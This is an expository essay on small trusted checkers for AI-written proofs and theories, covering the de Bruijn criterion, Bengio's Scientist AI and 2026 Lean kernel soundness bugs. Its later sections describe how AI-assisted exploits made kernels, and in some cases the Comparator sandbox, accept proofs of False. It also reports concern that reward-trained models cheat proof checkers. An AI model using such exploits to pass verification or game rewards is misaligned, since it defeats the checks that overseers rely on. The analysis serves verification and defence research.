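# Small Trusted Checkers for Untrusted Machine Reasoning: the de Bruijn Criterion, from Proofs to Probabilistic Theories

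## Why would anyone want a small checker for a machine's theories?

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Many proof assistants meet the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas Govert de Bruijn. The criterion requires a proof assistant to output proofs that a small, independent, auditable program, called the kernel, can check. If the kernel accepts a proof, a mathematician can use the proof without trusting whoever or whatever wrote it, including an AI system.

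Empirical science has nothing comparable to a small proof checker. AI systems now propose scientific theories as well as proofs, and some designs attach a probability to each theory. A neural network typically produces that probability, and no small program can confirm it.

### Finding and checking

A small checker is appealing because many answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. Factoring is the standard example. RSA-896 is a 270-digit challenge number, the product of two primes. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors, which Weis found with Anthropic's AI model Claude on September 19, 2026. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the search used idle processors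 and that the record was the second in 16 days.

Confirming the result takes one multiplication. A laptop does it instantly, and a person could do it on paper with about 18,000 single-digit products. Nobody who does the multiplication needs to trust Claude, the factoring software or the graphics processors. The pair of factors is a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple program confirm an answer without repeating the search for it. The multiplication would still confirm the result even if factoring became easier and the search took only an afternoon.

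A theory about the world may assign a definite probability to the data, and in simple cases anyone can check that probability, as one can check a factorization by multiplying the factors.

### Seven seeds out of ten

A gardener sows ten seeds in a tray and notes, in order, which germinate. Seven do. Under Theory A, each seed has a 1/2 chance of germinating, independently of the others. Under Theory B, all the seeds share one unknown germination rate, and before the experiment every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

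The likelihood of a theory is the probability, or probability density, that it gives to the observed data. Theory A gives the exact sequence a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. Theory B has no single likelihood until someone fixes the rate. At a rate r, the sequence has probability r⁷(1 − r)³, which is about 1/450 at r = 0.7 and about one in 14 million at r = 0.1. The marginal likelihood is the average of these values over the unknown rate, weighted by the prior probability of each rate:

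∫₀¹ r⁷(1 − r)³ dr = 7! × 3! / 11! = 1/1320

Theory B contains the best-fitting rate but scores slightly lower than theory A, because its average also includes rates such as 0.1, which fit the tray very badly.

By Bayes' rule, a theory's posterior (its probability after the data) is proportional to its prior (its probability before the data) times its likelihood. If the two theories have equal priors, these cancel, and the posterior for A is 1320 / (1320 + 1024), or 56%.

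| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of the exact sequence | 1/1024 | 1/1320 |
| Log score | −6.93 | −7.19 |
| Posterior | 56% | 44% |
| Chance that an eleventh seed germinates | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened, and higher is better. Logarithms turn products into sums, which keeps the numbers manageable with thousands of observations. The last row gives each theory's forecast. Someone unsure which theory is right can average the two forecasts, weighting them by posterior probability, to get 57%.

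Ten seeds are weak evidence. If 70 of 100 seeds had germinated, the same calculation would favour B by about 427 to 1. Seven seeds out of ten can germinate in 120 ways, so recording only the count instead of the whole sequence multiplies both likelihoods by 120 and leaves the posterior for A at 56%. But the posterior does depend on the prior, and a gardener who starts out 80% confident in B would correctly calculate 24% for A from the same ten seeds.

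Theory B also fits into five lines of code:

```
def theory_B(tray):
    rate = sample(Uniform(0, 1))
    for seed in tray:
        observe(Bernoulli(rate), seed)
    return rate
```

This is a probabilistic program, which defines a probability model in code by drawing random values and conditioning on data. The second line draws a rate, r, at random. The fourth line compares each recorded seed with a yes-or-no draw at that rate (a Bernoulli draw), and multiplies the run's weight by r if the seed germinated and by 1 − r if it did not. After ten seeds the weight is r⁷(1 − r)³. The average weight over all possible runs is the marginal likelihood, 1/1320. Replacing the second line with `rate = 1/2` gives theory A.

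### Scientist AI

Machines have compared rival theories since at least the 2000s, when a robot scientist called Adam studied yeast genes (King 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). Adam represented competing hypotheses as statements in logic, ran physical experiments to tell them apart, and revised the probability of each.

Scientist AI, from the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, is a far more general design. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Scientist AI is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, so that people can use it for research or to block harmful actions by other AI systems.

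Bengio suggested in an earlier blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, that hypotheses could be computer programs, each with a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its description length in bits. Such a prior can matter more than the data. If theory B took three more bits to write down than theory A, A would start out eight times as probable, and its probability after the ten seeds would be 91% instead of 56%.

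Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, kept the preference for short theories but left open which language to use when measuring length. They split the system into two parts. A world model generates theories about cause and effect and weights each by its prior times its likelihood. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over the weighted theories, much as the 57% forecast averages over A and B.

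The seed tray is easy because its single unknown has an integral that can be solved exactly, which is rarely true of larger theories. Bengio and colleagues use the example of wet grass. It may be simple to calculate how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains, but calculating how likely rain is, given wet grass, requires summing over snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause. The number of combinations grows very quickly, so they propose a neural network that learns to approximate the answer.

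The same network may also help to set the weights on the theories. A theory of any realistic size covers only part of the world, so its likelihood requires an average over everything it leaves out, and the 2025 proposal allows the inference machine to estimate that average. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that theories that need a lot of computation for inference will tend to get likelihoods that are too low. They see some merit in this, since it explains why a system with limited computing power would use chemistry for large molecules, where quantum physics is exact but impractical to compute. It also means that a theory's weight depends on both how well it fits the data and how well the network can do inference with it.

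*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the later version of the design, which has a Predictor and an Explainer. The Predictor takes a natural-language statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training data separate what people said from what is true. If a seed merchant advertises that 90% of the seeds germinate, the data record only that the merchant made the claim. The claim itself is a latent (unobserved) statement, and the Predictor has to assign it a probability.

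The Predictor can answer a question directly, or the Explainer can first propose latent statements that bear on it. In the second case, the Predictor assigns probabilities to those statements, and the system averages over them to reach its answer. The system can return the statements with the answer as an explanation trace. Every probability in the trace comes from the Predictor, and the paper describes the Explainer as "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth".

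The mathematics of the 2026 version does use explicit programs. Each candidate causal model is a program, the prior gives every program some probability, and Bayes' rule defines the posterior. But nobody runs the programs to get an answer. Instead, the network is trained to approximate the posterior, and its output is used in place of the calculation. Bengio and colleagues accept that in practice this output will never represent an exactly consistent probability distribution.

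### A readable theory with an opaque number

Suppose a system of this kind is given the seed tray data, and the gardener asks whether an eleventh seed will germinate. The trace contains one latent statement, "the germination rate is exactly 1/2", with a probability of 0.71. The chance of germination is 0.50 if the statement is true and 0.67 if it is false, so the overall chance is 0.55.

Any gardener can read that trace and check the last step, because 0.71 × 0.50 + 0.29 × 0.67 comes to 0.55. But the trace doesn't show where the 0.71 came from. Equal priors and the two theories above would give 0.56 instead. The 0.71 might reflect a different prior, sound background knowledge about seeds, a bad approximation, or a deliberate distortion, and the trace would look the same in each case. A neural network in this role is an opaque scorer, meaning that it returns a probability without a derivation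 that anyone can inspect. The 2025 paper concedes much of this. People will be able to ask for the leading explanations, but the more precise answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable", just as a physicist who knows the equations of fluid flow still judges moving water by intuition.

As a safeguard, the 2026 design's training objective penalises probabilities that disagree with one another, so a rationale that sounds plausible but fails to support its conclusion should raise the Predictor's training loss. Outsiders can run a similar test on any model. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven current language models, none trained this way, for the probability of an event and, in separate calls, for the probability of each possible hidden cause and of the event given each cause. By the law of total probability, the direct answer should equal the average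 of the event's probabilities given each cause, weighted by the probability of that cause. The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed substantial inconsistency that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so the test picks up real mistakes even when the tester does not know the right answer.

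It misses others. The gardener's trace passes with 0.71 in it, and would also pass with 0.05 there if the total were adjusted to match. A model can agree closely with itself and still be some way from the truth. Potash, which also measured accuracy, found that GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its own breakdowns by an average of 0.08 in log-odds, and from the truth by 0.34. Near even chances, 0.1 on this scale is about 2.5 percentage points. Some of the error was unavoidable, since many of the items gave chances only in words such as "usually".

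More training should bring the Predictor's probabilities closer to the true posterior. Bengio and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions, confident answers that the true posterior doesn't support become vanishingly rare as computation grows. This claim is about questions overall, and they allow that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on particular ones. They also allow that the network could contain beliefs that are never expressed in words. A proof kernel checks each proof individually, and someone deciding whether to act on one probability would want the same kind of check.

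For the seed tray, that probability clearly could come instead from an explicit program, with a likelihood that a small checker verifies. An AI system would submit the five lines of theory B, the ten observations, the claimed value of 1/1320 and a short derivation of the integral. The checker would accept this claim and would reject a claim of 1/1000, whoever or whatever had written it. Its acceptance would not show that a uniform prior is sensible for seeds. It is also unclear whether theories as large as those Scientist AI is meant to handle could take this form, or how much accuracy they would lose if they did.

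## What is the de Bruijn criterion, and how does a proof kernel work?

Around 1966 de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language for writing mathematics so exactly that a computer could check every line. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, he separated checking proofs from finding them. He compared a program that finds proofs to a professor, who does the harder work but can choose the topics, and a checker to a student, who has to cope with whatever the professor presents.

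The main test came in the early 1970s, when L.S. van Benthem Jutting translated a whole textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, into Automath. Landau had written it in unusually full detail, and Jutting followed the text without simplifying it. The computer checked the entire translation, and although memory was a problem, speed never was. De Bruijn reports that the translation's length and the checking time grew only in proportion to the length of the original, whereas in a badly designed system they could grow exponentially.

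De Bruijn also hoped that machines would fill in the routine gaps in proofs, and he preferred programs that output the proofs they found. A program that filled a gap but discarded the proof was a "black box system", which he considered slightly unethical.

The criterion got its name in 1997 in *The Impact of the Lambda Calculus in Logic and Computer Science*, where the Dutch logician Henk Barendregt asked for public proofs that "a reasonably simple proof-checker" could verify. People should be able to verify the checker "by hand", according to the passage that pqnelson quotes in *On Kernel Size*. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk later put more weight on independence, meaning that anyone who doubts that a proof has passed can run their own checker.

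### Proofs as terms

Automath checks proofs by type checking, the same operation that stops a programmer from multiplying a number by a word. Every expression has a type; 3, for example, has the type "natural number". In Automath and in later systems such as Coq (now called Rocq) and Lean, each proposition also gives a type, whose members are the proofs of that proposition. People write "h is a proof of A" as h : A, just as they write "3 is a natural number" as 3 : ℕ. An expression that stands for a proof is called a proof term.

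De Bruijn explains the idea with a theorem about two functions, p and q, which states that if x is a real number and p(x) > 3, then q(x) < 5. To apply the theorem to a + b, a user has to supply that number and a proof that p(a + b) > 3. The checker treats the number and the proof the same way, confirming that each has the right type. The theorem works like a function that takes the number and the proof and returns a proof that q(a + b) < 5.

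Two rules do most of the work. Färber (2021), in *Small, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting*, gives them in a form that suits many logics. Simplified, they are:

- Application: if f has type X → Y and x has type X, then f x has type Y.
- Abstraction: if t has type Y whenever x has type X, then λx : X. t has type X → Y.

The expression λx : X. t is the function that takes any x of type X and returns t. The arrow in X → Y can be read as "a function from X to Y" or as "X implies Y", and the rules are the same for both.

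### Checking one short proof

Suppose an AI system submits a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A". The kernel already has three constants that define how "and" behaves, for any propositions X and Y:

```
pair  : X → Y → (X and Y)
left  : (X and Y) → X
right : (X and Y) → Y
```

The AI system sends a claim and a term:

```
claim: (A and B) → (B and A)
term:  λp : (A and B). pair (right p) (left p)
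```

The term takes any proof p of "A and B", extracts the proofs of A and B, and pairs them with the proof of B first. A full term would also spell out which propositions stand for X and Y at each use. The kernel works out the type of each piece, from the inside out.

| Piece of the term | Rule | Type |
|---|---|---|
| p | Assumed, on entering the λ | A and B |
| right p | Application | B |
| left p | Application | A |
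| pair (right p) (left p) | Application, twice | B and A |
| the whole term | Abstraction | (A and B) → (B and A) |

The last type matches the claim, so the kernel accepts. It did no searching and needed no insight into why the proof works.

Now suppose the system fails to swap the two halves and sends `λp : (A and B). pair (left p) (right p)`. Every step still type-checks, but the final type is (A and B) → (A and B). The term is a correct proof of a different, trivial theorem, and the kernel rejects it because its type doesn't match the claim.

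A term containing `right (left p)` fails earlier. Here `left p` has type A, but `right` needs a proof of some "X and Y". No rule applies, so the kernel stops there.

A dishonest author would do better to tamper with the list of constants. If the list included `cheat : X` for every proposition X, then `cheat` would be a valid proof of anything, including a contradiction. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) therefore insist in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* that the checker get the axioms and the theorem statement from a trusted source, and only the proof from the untrusted party.

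Real kernels of this kind also need a conversion rule, under which two types count as the same if they compute to the same thing. For example, a proof that a tray holds 7 + 3 seeds is also a proof that it holds 10. Applying the rule requires the kernel to run computations, some of which would take impossibly long. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) suggests that the program that found the proof could write down the steps of each computation. The proof would then be longer but easier to check, because the checker would only have to follow those steps.

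### The LCF design

Robin Milner's proof assistant Stanford LCF ran in 1972 on a computer that could address little more than one megabyte of memory, and stored proofs quickly filled it. For the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs, as Paulson (2022) recounts in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*.

Discarding proofs is safe only if nothing except a proof can produce a theorem. Milner got this guarantee from the programming language. "Theorem" is a protected data type, and only the kernel's functions can create values of that type. Each function carries out one rule of logic. To prove the swap, a program calls the kernel five times:

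1. Assume "A and B".
2. Take the right half, which gives B under that assumption.
3. Take the left half, which gives A under that assumption.
4. Pair them, which gives "B and A" under that assumption.
5. Discharge the assumption, which gives "(A and B) implies (B and A)".

Each call to the kernel returns a theorem, and the system can then discard the steps that produced it. The rest of the proof assistant may be large, badly written or even malicious, but code that tries to create the theorem "false" directly will not compile.

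An LCF system produces no certificate, so a sceptic can't check the proof independently and has to trust the kernel that ran. With a stored proof, the sceptic can write a new checker and trust only that checker and the logic. Paulson therefore treats LCF as an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion. Others use the term more loosely. Wiedijk, in *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, counts LCF-style systems such as HOL Light as meeting the criterion because their kernels are small. But the stricter reading, which requires a stored proof, matters when the proof's author is untrusted, because people who don't trust each other's software can then check the same proof.

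Paulson doesn't think the stored proof is worth the memory it takes. He writes that proofs have grown as fast as computers and that it is still easy to run out of memory. A post on the blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) also argues that requiring a proof assistant to store proofs is too stringent. Paulson would rather see readable proof scripts, the high-level text that users write. Both designs ignore the script, but readers can follow a clear one without trusting any software, and may notice a wrong definition when a step isn't what they expected.

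Storing proofs is now practical, though it still takes considerable space. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for programs that check Lean proofs, includes a 5.9 GB export of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. In late November 2026, the official kernel used 9.9 GB of memory and about 34 minutes of processor time to check it. The fastest entry, an independent checker called nano-lean, used 5.0 GB and 63 seconds.

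The site also shows that independent programs can check the same stored proof. It listed 36 entries, in languages from Rust and Haskell to COBOL and TeX, and ran them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and several independent checkers got all of them right. Some other entries accepted at least one invalid proof, so a second checker helps only if it reliably rejects invalid proofs.

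The two designs can also be combined. Isabelle, an LCF-style system, can record proof terms for a separate program to check.

### How small is small?

| Kernel or checker | Lines of code | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | about 700 | Wiedijk |
| Princeton checker for machine code | under 2,700, including the theorem's definitions | Appel and colleagues |
| Isabelle | about 5,000 | Wiedijk |
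| HOL4 | about 6,000 | Wiedijk |
| ProofPower | about 7,000 | Wiedijk |
| Coq | about 14,000 | Wiedijk |

Wiedijk's counts come from a research proposal written after 2006, so current figures will differ. Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof* puts HOL Light's kernel at fewer than 500 lines, perhaps because of a different counting method.

Wiedijk also cites a rate of about two bugs per thousand lines for ordinary production software, and an estimate of 0.1 for software on NASA space missions. At the ordinary rate, HOL Light's kernel would have one or two bugs and Coq's would have 28. At the NASA rate, HOL Light's would probably have none and Coq's would have one or two. Most bugs in a kernel wouldn't let it accept a false theorem, but these figures explain why people care about its size. Pollack repeats a remark by J Moore, who co-wrote the early prover NQTHM, that its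 code was once longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a sceptic would have had less to read by checking the proofs directly.

The Princeton checker was an attempt to build the smallest checker that could handle a practical task, proof-carrying code. The supplier of a program also sends a proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The programs were machine code for the Sparc processor, and the theorem was that a program never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes memory outside a given range. Java virtual machines, which also protect computers from untrusted programs, required users to trust between 50,000 and 200,000 lines of code.

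Of the Princeton team's 2,700 lines of trusted code, 1,865 define the theorem. More than half of these describe what each Sparc instruction does, and only 105 define "safe". The other 800 or so are the program that checks proofs and then loads and runs the machine code. Appel and colleagues made the checker so small that most of the trusted code describes a physical processor.

Kernels also tend to grow. Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than Coq's, and *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2025) notes that nobody reported a soundness bug (an error that lets a checker accept a proof of something false) in Lean 3's kernel. For Lean 4, developers extended the kernel, partly for speed, with features such as built-in arithmetic on large numbers, and the changes introduced some soundness bugs.

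### Verified kernels

A small kernel is also more realistic to prove correct. Wiedijk describes two early attempts. In one, from the late 1990s, Bruno Barras formalised the theory behind Coq inside Coq and extracted from it a verified checker of a few hundred lines. In practice nobody used it. Coq's working kernel was more than ten thousand lines long and relied on programming features that the extracted program couldn't have.

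John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, started from the working code instead. In 2006 he used HOL Light to verify a simplified version of its own kernel, in a project known as HOL in HOL. The simplified version couldn't check existing proofs because it lacked features they needed. Harrison had also translated the code into logic by hand. According to *Isabelle's Metalogic* (Nipkow and Roßkopf, 2021), Kumar and colleagues later went much further. They proved a fuller version of HOL sound and produced a kernel verified down to machine code, using CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler.

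Isabelle's kernel is harder to verify because its developers optimised it for performance. It runs several threads at once, which has caused a soundness problem. Nipkow and Roßkopf instead verified a separate checker for Isabelle's proof terms. If this checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows in their formal definition of Isabelle's logic, regardless of what the kernel did. The checker is slow, and in 2021 it could handle only theories of moderate size.

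Carneiro's Lean4Lean, a checker for Lean written in Lean, can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro has verified only parts of it, and the largest gap in the theory concerns inductive types, which Lean uses to define the natural numbers and most other data. The effort has exposed one soundness bug in Lean's kernel, since fixed.

No project of this kind can remove all doubt about the logic itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If HOL Light could prove, from its own axioms alone, that its full kernel never accepts a proof of "false", it would have proved that its logic is consistent, which the theorem rules out. Harrison therefore added an axiom that a very large type exists, and used it to prove the result. Carneiro's earlier consistency proof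 for Lean also assumes standard set theory plus a series of very large infinite sets called inaccessible cardinals, which together go beyond what Lean itself can prove. Because of changes in Lean 4, this proof no longer applies directly.

Wiedijk doesn't consider this a serious problem. The assumption that a logic is consistent takes a few lines to state, and logicians can study it. The kernel is hundreds of lines of intricate code, and verification can show that the code follows the logic.

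A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that it is consistent. De Bruijn likewise thought that if we doubt a story, the narrator's assurance that it is true shouldn't reassure us, and "we should prefer to get support from a different person".

### Believing a machine-checked proof

Pollack imagines receiving computer files that supposedly contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and asks how anyone could come to believe the theorem on that basis. This involves two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the files contain a valid derivation in the stated logic, which a machine can check. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formal statement means what Fermat's Last Theorem means. A machine can't settle this because it requires comparing a formal statement with an informal one.

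Between them, the two questions cover the whole trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for a checked result to be believed:

- the logic and its axioms
- the statement, with every definition it depends on
- the checker
- the software that reads the files and displays formulas, since a faulty display could show people a different theorem from the one checked
- the compiler, the operating system and the hardware.

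The list leaves out the AI system or person that found the proof, the search software, and all the lemmas and definitions used only inside the proof. These could run to millions of lines, and nobody has to read them.

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people could never trust machine-checked proofs as they trust ordinary ones. They thought people could only take a machine's verdict on faith, whereas mathematicians come to believe a theorem gradually, by discussing it, reusing it and failing to find mistakes. Pollack agrees that belief depends on a community, but replies that the community can check a machine's verdict independently. People can read a small checker, write their own, and run the same proof on different machines. Compilers and processors are the easiest parts to swap, and Pollack finds it incredible that checks using independent ones would all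 wrongly accept the same proof.

Some doubt remains even when the whole computer has been verified, because the verification relies on a physical theory of how the circuits behave. Belief in a machine-checked proof therefore depends partly on experimental science.

Pollack also considers proofs that rely on random choices. These can be much shorter than ordinary proofs, but they carry a small, known chance of error. Someone who makes the random choices may reasonably believe the result, but a written record of those choices should not convince anyone else, because whoever wrote it could have picked outcomes that gave the desired result. A reader therefore has to rerun the procedure with fresh randomness.

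The second question, about meaning, is usually manageable in mathematics. A reader of the supposed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only has to study the statement, the assumptions and the definitions they use, which is also part of reading an ordinary proof. Paulson expects more trouble when people formalise something in the real world, because the match between a formal definition and real conditions is "inherently imprecise". His main complaint is about computer security, where researchers have often formalised systems in dubious ways that favour the result they want. A kernel would correctly accept those proofs.

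## Have small proof kernels withstood AI-written proofs?

In 2026, Lean's kernel checked AI-written proofs that settle some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. That same year, people using AI systems found several ways to make it accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's developers fixed these flaws quickly, and an AI system's ordinary mistakes were unlikely to trigger them because the exploits needed specially constructed input. But the de Bruijn criterion is supposed to protect users even from hostile authors, and Lean's kernel failed to provide that protection for part of the year.

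### What AI systems proved

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems, including a construction of non-sofic groups, whose existence had been a central open question in group theory. An internal model found the arguments, using about $2,000 of computation at list prices. It then rewrote all ten as Lean proofs that the kernel could check.

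A second release, on October 6, was much larger and less thoroughly checked. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 problems and withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The three withdrawn papers had a sign error, and none came with Lean code. This is consistent with formalisation catching errors, but it is weak evidence, since three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formalisations as it obtained them.

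Anthropic used its model Claude to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that a team of Claude agents produced 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean over eleven days in August. People wrote only one line of the Lean, the statement of the theorem.

Claude has also found new mathematics, and Anthropic describes one such result, about the Riemann zeta function. Claude had subagents review the proofs, search for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined the work. Meanwhile, Claude and Eric Easley, also at Anthropic, produced a Lean version, which passes Comparator, the standard validation tool.

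### How people check an untrusted proof

A Lean file can run code while Lean compiles it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) explains that this code can change what the word "theorem" does, or write to the disk. Successful compilation is therefore weak evidence that a proof is valid when its author may be hostile. Anthropic put the Fermat proof through three stronger checks.

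The simplest check is an axiom audit, which lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Mathlib relies on three standard axioms. An unfinished proof can compile if it uses the placeholder `sorry`, but the audit exposes that too. Anthropic set up its final build to fail if the theorem depended on any axiom beyond the standard three.

Comparator, a tool from the Lean Focused Research Organization, gives stronger protection. Someone the user trusts writes a short reference file that states the theorem. Comparator processes the submitted file in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, and exports its definitions and proofs as plain data. It then confirms that the submission proves the reference statement using only permitted axioms, and replays the whole proof through the kernel. The exported data can't run code, so unless the submission escapes the sandbox, a hostile author can attack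 the kernel only through the proof.

Independent kernels can check the same data. The main one is Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in Rust, which accepted every part of the Fermat proof. The Lean Kernel Arena tests the checkers themselves.

A small checker doesn't guarantee that a sceptic can repeat the check. A clean build of the Fermat proof takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores with 512 GB of memory. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the proof. The author ran out of memory trying to compile it, and declined to make any claims about it until Anthropic provided access to a machine of that size.

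### Proofs of False

People who test kernels look for a proof of the proposition False, because a contradiction implies every statement. In March 2026, an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven such proofs in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. By July, people using newer models were finding them in Lean.

Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to reject certain definitions that contained leftover variables. Version 4.32.1 fixed the bug on July 22. According to its release notes (Lean, 2026), only hostile code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. Such code could already cheat in cruder ways, and Comparator keeps it out.

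Comparator did not stop the next exploit. On July 25, Ramana Kumar, who co-wrote the formally verified proof checker Candle, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof.

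According to the official account, which forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel skipped a type check on one part of certain complicated definitions, so that part could contain an invalid expression. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day. They warned in the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.2 that the exploit worked even against Comparator.

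The next full release, on August 10, fixed five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Two of the five could get past Comparator, according to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.0.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more routes to False, which he had found using the company's internal models:

- **Stored comparisons.** The kernel kept a record of expressions it had found to be equal, and chained them together: if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. But its equality test sometimes misses real equalities, so its answer about A and C could depend on which comparisons it had made earlier. A crafted definition could exploit the inconsistency.
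- **A wrong default.** One function decides whether an expression is a proposition. When it couldn't tell, it answered "no" instead of rejecting the expression, and the kernel then skipped a safeguard.
- **An overflowing counter.** Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for Lean programs, counts how many times a program refers to each object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, crafted input could push a count past its maximum and corrupt the kernel's memory.

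Lean's developers fixed all three in a patch release on August 21. Version 4.34.0, released on September 14, included the same fixes and further safeguards, described in its release notes (Lean, 2026). For example, the kernel now checks some of the rules it generates itself, which it previously accepted without checking.

The overflowing counter was one of several faults in the software beneath the kernel. The August patch also stopped Lean from using old versions of the arithmetic library GMP, which had bugs that could make Lean accept incorrect results. In September the security company Trail of Bits published a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean's editor marked as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a fault in how Lean extracts part of a string, which the company had found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code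 review. The GMP bugs and the string fault were both in the trusted base, though neither was an error in the kernel's logic.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz episode, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, not just Lean.

### Is a second kernel independent?

Independent kernels have now wrongly accepted the same proof. Pollack thought it unbelievable that checks on independent compilers and processors would all do this. The table shows how two alternatives to Lean's official kernel, nanoda and Carneiro's Lean4Lean, fared against four of the bugs.

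| Bug in the official system | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped check (Collatz) | No such bug, but an older version accepted the proof because of a different one | Had the same bug |
| Stored comparisons | Rejected both known exploits | Rejects the Arena's test of this bug |
| Wrong default | Accepted the bogus proof | Believed not to have the bug |
| Overflowing counter | Not vulnerable, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime | Uses Lean's runtime |

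The false proof in the Collatz episode needed two distinct bugs, so the official account concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works as long as users keep both programs up to date. The wrong-default bug undermines that conclusion. According to the Lean (2026) notes for the August patch, nanoda accepted the same bogus proof, and updating it beforehand wouldn't necessarily have helped.

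A second kernel makes an attack harder, but we can't work out how much harder from error rates on ordinary proofs. If each of two kernels wrongly accepted one flawed proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. That might be a fair estimate for accidental flaws, but an attacker can study both programs and search for one proof that passes both, and may succeed even if the bugs are unrelated. In the Collatz disproof, the expression that the official kernel never examined was also one that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that both bugs came to light at about the same time, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

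Kernels can share bugs because they share code or ideas. Lean4Lean's code for handling the definitions involved in the Collatz bug was ported from the official kernel, so it was missing the same check. Lean also lacks a complete mathematical specification. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a Lean programmer called Thomas complains that Lean's type theory is "whatever the kernel accepts". Anyone writing a second kernel therefore has to use the first as a reference, and may copy its mistakes.

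Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a page on the Kernel Arena, gives results from 18 programs on a proof that exploits the stored-comparisons bug. Twelve rejected it and two gave no verdict. The four that accepted it were an old version of the official kernel, two alternative checkers called rpylean and nyaya, and parse-only, which presumably just reads the file. Using checkers that work in different ways may help more than adding more checkers. Joachim Breitner's lean-inductive-models, for example, works towards translating complicated definitions into simpler ones that a simpler kernel could check, and it caught both known exploits of this bug.

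Thomas and his co-author Max have bet $256 on whether these defences will hold. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, but nobody notices the flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

Max argues that AI companies reward models for proofs that Lean accepts, and that models trained on rewards tend to find ways to cheat. Max also thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its bugs by looking for them, or whether some turned up because a model was cheating during training.

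Thomas agrees that models will cheat and that people will find more soundness bugs, but expects experts to notice the exploits. If someone writes the malformed Collatz definition as ordinary Lean source, for instance, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. According to a comment accompanying the bet, everyone who reviewed Kumar's proof could tell that it relied on an exploit, and so could Claude. Thomas is more worried about a small exploit hidden in millions of lines of machine-written code. This worry is serious because a kernel is most useful when the proof is too long for anyone to read.

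### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

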